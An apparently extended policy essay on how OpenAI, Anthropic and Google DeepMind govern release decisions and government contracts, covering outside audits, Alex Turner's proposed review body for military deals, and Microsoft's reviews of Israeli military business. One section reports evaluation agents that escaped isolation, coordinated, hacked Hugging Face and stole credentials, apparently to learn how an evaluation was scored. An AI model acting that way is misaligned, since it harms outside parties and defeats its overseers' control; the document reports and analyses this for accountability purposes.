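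Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone they name makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group and can act before it advises, though the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

Anthropic relies more on a periodic report about all its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Each report must cover what the models can do, what protections exist, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve the report and decide on release. If their case relies heavily on the argument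 that other developers create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in requiring outside review. At least one outsider must examine a Risk Report if it covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also demand a review, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties there. Anthropic shows them a nearly unredacted report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they are free to criticise how the company treated them. However,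 they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic need not wait for them to finish. About once a year, another outsider is to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. This may catch errors, but it is hardly an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

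Google DeepMind's framework follows the same sequence, with thresholds called critical capability levels, and leaves the decision to Google's own governance bodies. Google alone can also rewrite the document, as it did with the principles that once contained its weapons pledge.

### A lawful use that people object to

If an intelligence agency wanted a model to search location records it had bought legally, OpenAI's framework would not cover the request. The search needs no skill in biology or hacking, and any harm would be a loss of privacy and political freedom, which the framework's definition of severe harm leaves out. A model that picks out possible targets in drone footage would also fall outside the framework's three areas.

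OpenAI chose to limit the scope of its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it removed persuasion because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. This is a reasonable way to keep a technical policy focused, but it also means the framework gives little support to a claim about oversight in national security.

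The framework can still apply to a model that OpenAI sells to an army. OpenAI has to reassess a model if it changes the deployment conditions so much that its earlier reports no longer fit, and a government version with fewer refusals might qualify. Offensive hacking is both a tracked capability and something a military customer would want. But the reassessment would cover how dangerous the capability is and how strong the safeguards are, and nobody would have to ask whether this customer should use the capability for this purpose.

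The framework may even favour wider access for a government buyer. OpenAI accepts, as one argument for the safety of a dangerous model, that its recipients will not misuse it, and the evidence can include identity checks and "trusted customer relationships". A defence ministry with vetted staff would probably do well on that test. The test makes sense for keeping the model away from terrorists, but it is much less useful if the fear is that the ministry itself will go too far.

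OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A mistaken airstrike could meet that threshold. But the document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. A strike that officers ordered on a model's advice would not obviously fall under any of them.

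Anthropic comes closest to covering contracts, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must review major ones for consistency with its safety framework. But the officer is an employee, and the framework deals with catastrophic risk. Anthropic leaves most other harms to its usage policy, which contained its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could therefore demand an end to those limits without asking for any change to the safety framework. One potential overlap is sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic expects that this risk may in time apply to systems inside governments, but a review of it would examine the model's behaviour, not the customer's aims.

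### OpenAI's committee and the Hugging Face break-in

For the risks the framework covers, the nearest thing to an outside decision-maker at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 as a committee of its board and later moved it to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured a rule that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security.

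Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data (transcript dated 12 May 2026). According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that management had not pushed back.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents then found another way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, where they copied private code and stole credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police.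 OpenAI's tools for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

Critics dispute how much the committee knew and did. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the break-in. In September, Not For Private Gain replied that no outsider knew whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes or had any part in the decision to resume. The group found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first. These are critics' judgements, and they show gaps in the public evidence more than misconduct. OpenAI could close most of these gaps by publishing what the committee knew and when.

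Not For Private Gain also asked whether the committee had reviewed the Pentagon contract. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee had the authority to review it, because OpenAI had not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the contractual terms that give the committee its approval right.

Outsiders can't agree on who does the work beneath the committee. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

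### How the framework handled Astra

On 7 August, a few weeks after the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it had not done so.

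OpenAI slowed down by pausing reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and holding back its largest planned run. It also isolated its test systems more strictly and monitored what the models did with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for that monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Companies do not usually commit that much just for appearances. If concerning activity appears to cross a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

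OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The public release came 27 days after the first warning.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them, although the framework was meant to settle them beforehand. That criticism seems fair. The thresholds worked, since they led the company to notice a danger, announce it and spend money addressing it. But OpenAI set the standard for "good enough" during the episode and then judged its own work against it. The safeguards may have been excellent, but the framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that they were.

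OpenAI is now revising the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan in August, and OpenAI has said it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. It has not said whether those organisations will have any say in release decisions.

### What METR investigated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them, published their own investigation of the break-in on 26 August. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing its answers.

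A framework describes what a company intends to do, and a press statement gives the company's own account of what happened. Outside review can help establish why something happened if the reviewers have access to the company's internal evidence. To work out why the agents acted, investigators needed evidence of the agents' reasoning and messages, most of which OpenAI controlled. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its servers but could not directly see the evaluation that led to those actions.

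The report, whose title begins *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers the agents rather than the company. Investigators would need interviews, internal messages and minutes of meetings to find out why staff let the evaluation continue in June, who approved its return in July and what the directors knew. METR has no legal power to demand this evidence. It depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and it did its work after the harm had occurred.

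Even so, people outside OpenAI reached the investigation's conclusions, which is the most important difference here from the Preparedness Framework. A similar inquiry into a defence contract would first need the customer's permission as well as the company's, and the records of what the model did might be on government systems.

### How well the promises have held

Anthropic made the best-known change to a safety framework on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The older text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to reduce the risk by other means in the meantime if it could not meet the required standard at once. But the commitment did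 not depend on what competitors did.

Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations alone. It calls this a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Just Security quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as saying it no longer made sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

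The argument is serious, and OpenAI had accepted part of it a year earlier. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must publicly admit that it is doing so, find that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic still promises that, if it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or believes it has lost the lead. The weakness is that Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company should try hard to do at least what it wants everyone else to be required to do.

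Anthropic gave up a central promise in its safety framework on the day that Amodei met Hegseth about the Pentagon's demands. Its stated reasons concern competitors and do not mention the Pentagon, so the timing alone does not prove that the two are connected. Anthropic's management had the authority both to give up that promise and to hold to the company's contract limits that same week, despite serious consequences.

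Smaller changes also show how a company revises rules it applies to itself. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists these changes openly, and most have a sensible explanation. Between February and July 2026 the company issued five versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still showed the last, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

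A company can be cautious without having promised to be. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its protections could catch up. Because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

The broadest evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises comes from an earlier set of eight commitments, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included attacking their own models to find flaws, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and reporting on capabilities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published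 by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies, including the defence contractor Palantir, scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. A high score shows that a company documents its work, not that the work is good. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The main fault they found was one of design, since nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role and a public report on what each company has done, for example after six months.

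None of the eight commitments covers sales to armies or intelligence services. The closest is a promise to report appropriate and inappropriate uses of a model. OpenAI's first place in the ranking is therefore not evidence of how it behaves as a defence supplier.

### Proposals for outside auditing

Several proposals would replace trust in a company's own reports with an audit. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of the most advanced developers. In January 2026, Brundage and a large group of co-authors proposed grading audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest, their checks are continuous and meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The grades would help because "independently audited" can describe anything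 from a week of testing a chatbot to permanent access to a company's records.

Anthropic supports a version of the same idea. It argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Until such a system exists, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could enforce quality through voluntary schemes. Its chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and calls for legislation, with outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The essay in Just Security proposes a body with binding powers that can act before harm occurs, and whose findings companies should treat as information that investors need.

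These proposals mostly concern the safety of models and the security of the companies that build them, so they cover a defence deployment only when the developer makes a claim about it. OpenAI, for example, claims that its safety stack lets it verify whether the Pentagon respects its red lines. An auditor with the right clearance could test this by checking which requests reach the classifiers, what they block and who reads the alerts. An audit of technical claims would not determine whether OpenAI should have accepted the contract's wording.

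Secrecy also limits outside review. Anthropic lists national security restrictions and contractual obligations among its reasons for cutting material from a public Risk Report. Its outside reviewers would see nearly all of the full report, but Anthropic may still withhold what the law forbids it to share. For a classified contract, that could include the uses a reviewer most needs to know about.

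## How would a company review body for government contracts work?

An audit can check a company's technical claims, but someone still has to judge whether the company should sign a particular contract. In March 2026, while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, designed a procedure for making that judgement. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his 25-page proposal of contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. He later published a general version that any company selling AI and cloud services could adopt. He calls it a Framework, but it deals with customers and contracts, whereas a safety framework deals with dangerous capabilities.

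The published version covers sales to any public body that can watch, investigate, detain or use force against people, from a foreign army to a town police department. The draft Turner showed to senior people at Google covered only the Fourteen Eyes, a group of Western countries that share intelligence.

### The standards for force and profiling

Turner's standard on force bars the company from supplying AI for a system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack. An identifiable official has to weigh the target, the danger to bystanders and the law of war, and reach an independent judgement. The standard also rules out systems that produce recommendations too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to evaluate properly, so clicking through a queue of them would not count. The standard applies even when the company's model is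 only one component of someone else's targeting system. Turner exempts logistics, research that involves no live targets, and defences against incoming missiles and drones.

This is stricter than OpenAI's July principles, which let officers approve a type of target and an area in advance. Turner sets no minimum time per decision. Instead, reviewers judge each case as a whole, considering how many recommendations each officer receives, how long the officer has, how good the information is and how the screen presents it. A fixed minimum would be easier to check, but thirty seconds may be plenty for a tank in open desert and far too little for a house in a city.

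The standard on profiling bars the use of bulk data to produce profiles, threat assessments or risk scores of people who have not already been singled out on the basis of particular facts. This covers data an agency bought as well as data it collected. Approval to examine everyone of one nationality, or everyone in a dataset, is not enough, and the AI's own output can't be the grounds for examining someone further. The agency needs a judge's order for American citizens, permanent residents and anyone on US soil. The rules for other people abroad are looser. In a war zone, an army may use AI to identify people it did not previously know about, but the standard on force applies to any attack on them.

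Turner's profiling standard also protects Americans whose data turns up by accident, so it avoids the weakness that Tillipman found in the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract. He concedes that the moral case for this protection does not depend on nationality, and attributes the different treatment of Americans and foreigners to politics and law.

Turner began his campaign because Google sold cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January. But the Framework excludes general-purpose computing, storage and databases, so it might not have covered much of that business.

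### Who reviews a contract, and when

The review body has seven members. At least four work in AI research or development, and two come from the teams that handle defence and other public customers. The last comes from outside AI research and engineering, for example a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. The Chief Scientist, the company's most senior researcher, appoints all seven, normally for two years. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, and at least four full-time staff prepare the cases.

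Turner gave two seats to people from the commercial side, partly to soften that side's opposition and partly because they know how defence contracting works. They must recuse themselves from reviewing any deal their own team arranged. The other five members have no career stake in defence revenue.

A contract needs review before signature if an AI researcher on the body judges that it might plausibly involve either standard. This threshold is low, and the people who want the sale don't decide whether it is met. Contracts for translation, logistics or maintenance go ahead at once, and the body checks them within 15 business days. Turner designed this split for speed, since most government contracts have nothing to do with targeting or profiling. Any two members can reopen an active contract at any time. If several agencies use a single contract, the body assesses each agency's use separately,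 so that several breaches under a large agreement are not hidden in one finding.

### An invented contract for target recommendations

Suppose a company that has adopted the Framework is negotiating with an army command. The company's model would study drone footage and intercepted messages and recommend targets to three officers, who would approve or reject them. The command expects 180 recommendations an hour, or 60 per officer, which leaves one minute for each target. The draft contract allows the model to be used for "all lawful purposes".

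A researcher on the body sees that the standard on force applies, so the company cannot sign yet. The body has ten business days, starting when it confirms that it has complete documents, and it decides what counts as complete. Because the contract allows every lawful use, the company must also obtain the army lawyers' memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. Turner wanted to cap delays, but his ten-day limit applies only to the reviewers, so if the army takes three months to release the memoranda, the ten days start only after that.

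On the tenth day the members still disagree about whether a minute is enough, so they issue a written hold, which gives them up to ten more business days. Without a hold or an adverse finding, the company could have signed the contract then. On the twentieth day they find the contract non-compliant. Turner requires findings to cite specific criteria and not a single measure, so they can't base this finding on the one-minute average alone. They add that officers see only a cropped image and the model's confidence score, which is too little to judge who else is nearby.

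The body reports to the Chief Scientist within two business days. The Chief Scientist then has two business days to either go ahead despite the finding or pass it to the chief executive, who can order changes or go ahead. A change might be a limit of 30 recommendations an hour, which would give each officer six minutes per recommendation. In this example, the chief executive overrides the finding, which nobody below these two executives may do.

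The chief executive must give the body a written explanation that responds to the specific finding. Turner allows 30 days for this, but a new contract can't proceed until the explanation is written, so the full 30 days matter mainly for contracts already running. If the chief executive writes it the same day, the company could sign about 24 business days after the review began, not counting the wait for documents.

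The members read the explanation and vote on whether to maintain their finding, which takes a simple majority. The vote does not stop the contract, but in its annual report to the company's AI staff, the body must count the override and state which of the two executives made it and whether the reviewers still disagreed. The report leaves out the written finding and any classified or commercially confidential details.

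Because the case concerns force, five votes out of seven also send the finding and explanation to a committee of the company's board within ten business days. A profiling case needs six. The committee may ask for a briefing but doesn't have to do anything.

These thresholds fit badly with the recusal rule. If both commercial members came from the team that negotiated the deal, only five people could vote, and all five would have to agree for the matter to reach the board. The six votes needed in a profiling case would be impossible. Turner may have meant the thresholds to fall when members step aside, but he wrote them as fixed numbers. He may not have thought hard about this step, because he included it as something he could concede in negotiations.

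Without waiting for the annual report, staff can ask whether their own project complies. An engineer on the targeting system who asked would learn within ten business days that it does not comply and that the chief executive overrode the finding. The company could not then require the engineer to stay on the project. I think this right could matter more in practice than the yearly count, because it lets people find out about the specific system they work on while the work is still going on.

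### Advice instead of a veto

Turner made the body advisory because a veto would have required executives to give up control of large contracts, and one of his stated aims was to cause as little pain as possible to the parts of the company likely to oppose it. He relies instead on executives' reluctance to let thousands of colleagues see that they overruled their own experts. This only works if staff believe the reviewers, which is why he includes fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and a ban on holding a member's findings against them in a performance review.

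The body can make only one kind of decision, which is whether the company may remove or weaken its monitoring, usage records, classifiers or ability to suspend a customer. Turner treats these tools differently because every other check depends on them. The company can more easily change what its models refuse to do, since an army may have good reason to ask a model about explosives. The Framework also keeps targeting and profiling work off networks where the company would lose these tools.

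Turner requires the company to be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which now conflicts with American policy. In June, three months after he wrote this, the White House told agencies to make sure that no company can stop them from using AI they have adopted. Turner had expected resistance to suspensions during military operations, so he left the decision to executives and let them restrict particular functions if a full suspension would endanger soldiers. But the White House objects to companies having the power to suspend at all. Unless an agency agreed to that power in advance, a company would struggle to write a Pentagon contract that met both sets of rules.

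Management can dissolve the body, but it must give all AI staff 30 days' notice, with its reasons and a list of unresolved findings. It must give the same notice if it cuts the budget, leaves seats empty or narrows the reviewers' access to contracts. Turner wanted to prevent what happened at Google, where management weakened the company's 2018 principles with little warning. The notice rule is only a company policy, so if executives ignored it, staff would have a strong complaint but no obvious way to enforce the rule.

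Turner also planned for laws to replace the Framework. If Congress passes binding rules on human control of weapons or on AI surveillance, with an independent enforcer, the company can retire its own standard on that subject, but only after the Chief Scientist and five of the seven members agree that the law protects people at least as well.

### The argument from legal liability

Turner added a legal argument for executives whom ethics alone would not persuade, based on *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. CACI, a defence contractor, had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $42 million jury verdict against CACI for conspiring to commit torture there. The court rejected the company's defence that it had worked under government direction. The former prisoners could sue the contractor even though they could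 not sue the government. Turner concluded that an AI company might likewise be held liable for harm its military customer causes, and that records of a careful review would help it show it had not been negligent.

The comparison is loose because CACI's own employees worked inside the prison, while an AI company may never learn how an army used its model. Turner accepts that no court has yet held an AI provider liable on a similar theory. Evidence of care is also a better defence against a claim of negligence than against one of conspiracy. And the records could hurt the company. In the invented case, they would show that its own experts had warned about the targeting system and that the chief executive had signed anyway.

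Turner proposes protecting the review body's records with legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. A company lawyer would attend every deliberation, without a vote, so that the records count as legal advice. Turner expects that people suing the company then couldn't obtain the records, but that the company could choose to show them to a court.

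He is probably too confident about this. To decide whether a discussion is privileged, American courts ask whether people were seeking legal advice, and a lawyer's presence alone is not enough. Researchers who judge a targeting system against company standards might not qualify. A company that shows a court some privileged papers may also have to hand over others on the same subject. If the privilege does hold, it weakens accountability, because neither the public nor anyone harmed by the system could read what the reviewers had found.

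### Dependence on one executive

Turner's review body is mostly internal. Even the member from outside AI research may be an employee. Outside consultants can answer particular questions, but they rely on what members tell them and cannot look at the contracts independently. The most independent person in the design is a neutral auditor who checks whether the customer complies, and the customer must approve the choice of auditor.

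The Chief Scientist has the most power over the body. They appoint the members, can remove one by giving the others a written explanation, and can override a finding without asking the chief executive. Turner accepted this because he thought any design has to trust someone at the start, and he wanted to limit that trust to one person and to the time needed to fill the seats.

Jeff Dean was that person at Google. He had helped build the company since its early years and co-led work on Gemini. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons and, in March 2026, a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner believed Google could not risk losing him.

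Dean had left Google by early August. If the company had adopted the Framework in March, it would have lost its one trusted executive within five months. Turner had planned for this by having the body's chair take over the Chief Scientist's powers under the Framework, including the power to appoint members, so the reviewers might have kept their independence. The chief executive could still have overridden them every time. The succession rule also doesn't protect against a Chief Scientist who fills the seats with compliant people.

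### What happened to the proposal at Google

This account of the proposal inside Google comes from Turner. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that early in his campaign he asked Dean how he could help end Google's work for Homeland Security, and Dean suggested writing to the company's top executives. Turner drafted the Framework in his own time and took it to a lunch with Dean on 17 March. He proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

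On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the document but expected an answer to take months. The senior staff never gave him their assessment. News of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon broke on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. He left the company on 9 June. He acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason for the silence that he did not know about.

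Hassabis puts less faith in formal structures. According to Turner, Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way that did not depend on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build trust within Google and keep a seat "at the table" where he could help decide safety questions. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. He has a point, since a senior executive can stop a bad deal before anyone drafts it, while a board may know too little or act too late. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, also has shares in the company and friends there, and acts where nobody outside the discussions can see. The April deal supports Turner's view, since he could find no binding concession in its reported terms, but he admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse.

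Hassabis has also maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he co-wrote the 2025 announcement that removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. He does support some outside oversight. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, describes his call for a standards body within the US government to oversee developers of the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But a body inside the government would be poorly placed to judge what that government buys.

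Google defended the Pentagon deal in a memo to staff, saying that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune also noted that Google can point to other companies that accepted similar terms and to the legal and business risks of refusing.

Google already had some internal review of military work, and Turner acknowledges that it seems to have led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract. This suggests that a company's own reviewers can sometimes stop a deal, but the purpose of that contract was clear. When a contract allows any lawful use, reviewers have no particular use to assess. The review body Turner proposed would have faced the same problem, which he tried to solve by demanding the government's legal memoranda.

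Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thought Google could then have walked away, and that an early show of independence might have persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to join it in a common position. The treatment of Anthropic makes walking away look riskier than it did in March, though a supplier as large as Google might have been harder to exclude.

### The staff who would receive the reports

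Turner's design depends on what employees do when they learn of an override. Google's staff have had mixed success in changing its military work. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition and several resigned over Project Maven, and Google gave up the contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its workforce, signed a letter asking leaders to cut off military users and set up a governance body to keep them out. Three months later Google had done neither, according to four people who spoke to TIME. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told staff that DeepMind would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of use.

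More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the classified deal in 2026, but Google went ahead with it. Current and former staff told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Employees have continued to leave. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

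An annual count of overrides would give employees better evidence than they had in any of these disputes. Management can answer a petition by saying that the signatories have not read the contract, but it could not say that of its own reviewers. Employees would still find it hard to make this evidence public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they may say. If the numbers stay inside the company, pressure on management would have to come from employees who resign, refuse work or organise.

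In May 2026, some of the London staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists their demands, which include an independent ethics oversight body, a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and the return of Google's old pledge on weapons and surveillance. The Communication Workers Union reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid, but Google pointed out that the wider workforce had not voted.

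The staff want more independence than Turner proposed, but their demand, as Nolan reports it, does not specify who would sit on the body or what it could do. They also want a broader right to refuse work. Turner would let engineers leave a project only after executives had overridden a finding against it, whereas the union's members could refuse even if every reviewer had approved the contract.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December a ballot was approaching on whether a union could negotiate for about 1,200 London employees. Google described the original request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which does not cover an ethics body.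 Even if the union wins the ballot, it may still have to persuade Google to discuss one.

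## What happened when outsiders examined technology companies' government work?

Google never set up Turner's review body, so nobody knows how it would have handled a real contract. But other technology companies have let outsiders examine their dealings with armies and police. Microsoft has commissioned at least four such reviews since 2019, and two of them are especially useful because they examined the same customer in the same year and reached different conclusions.

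### Microsoft's first review of its Israeli military business

In early 2025, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military had relied on Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza, and Microsoft employees protested. Microsoft reviewed the matter itself and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In an unsigned post in May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. In the same post, Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

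Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. It admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies ran. Microsoft later explained that it does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation, so it had not opened the files the ministry kept on Microsoft's own cloud either.

As further reassurance, the company said that armies typically run surveillance on their own software or a defence contractor's, and that it had supplied no such software to Israel. This may well have been true, but an army that writes its own surveillance software still needs somewhere to store the recordings.

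### The leaked documents and the second review

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partners in Israel, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate area of Azure. The unit's commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then worked together daily. In 2023 Microsoft estimated the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

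The documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters said they could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing supporting a 2025 shareholder proposal, goes beyond this evidence by describing the whole amount as recordings of Palestinian calls.

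Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by catching people who talked about attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity.

Nine days after publication, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical consultancy under the firm's direction. Microsoft said the new allegations were "precise" enough to merit a full and urgent review, and it promised to publish the factual findings. The reviewers could use Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Like the first team, they did not open anything the ministry had stored.

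On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence in its business records supporting "elements" of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

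That explanation is incomplete, because the reporters had also relied on Microsoft's own documents. The shareholders' briefing points out that the company already had this evidence during the first review. The first team either did not find it or did not understand what it meant, and outsiders can't tell which without the team's report. The second review probably went differently because the press had told the team which unit, which data centres and what kind of data to look for.

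The two teams also had to answer different questions. A reviewer has to know what officers did with the data to find out whether a cloud service helped to kill someone. A claim about storage is easier to test because storing millions of phone calls shows up in the vendor's bills. Microsoft has never withdrawn its May finding about harm and, judging by its public accounts, the second review did not test the allegation about airstrikes.

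### What changed afterwards

Microsoft stopped providing the services, but the surveillance probably continued. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had expected Microsoft's decision, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The officials have an obvious reason to play down any loss, but Microsoft itself refers to reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

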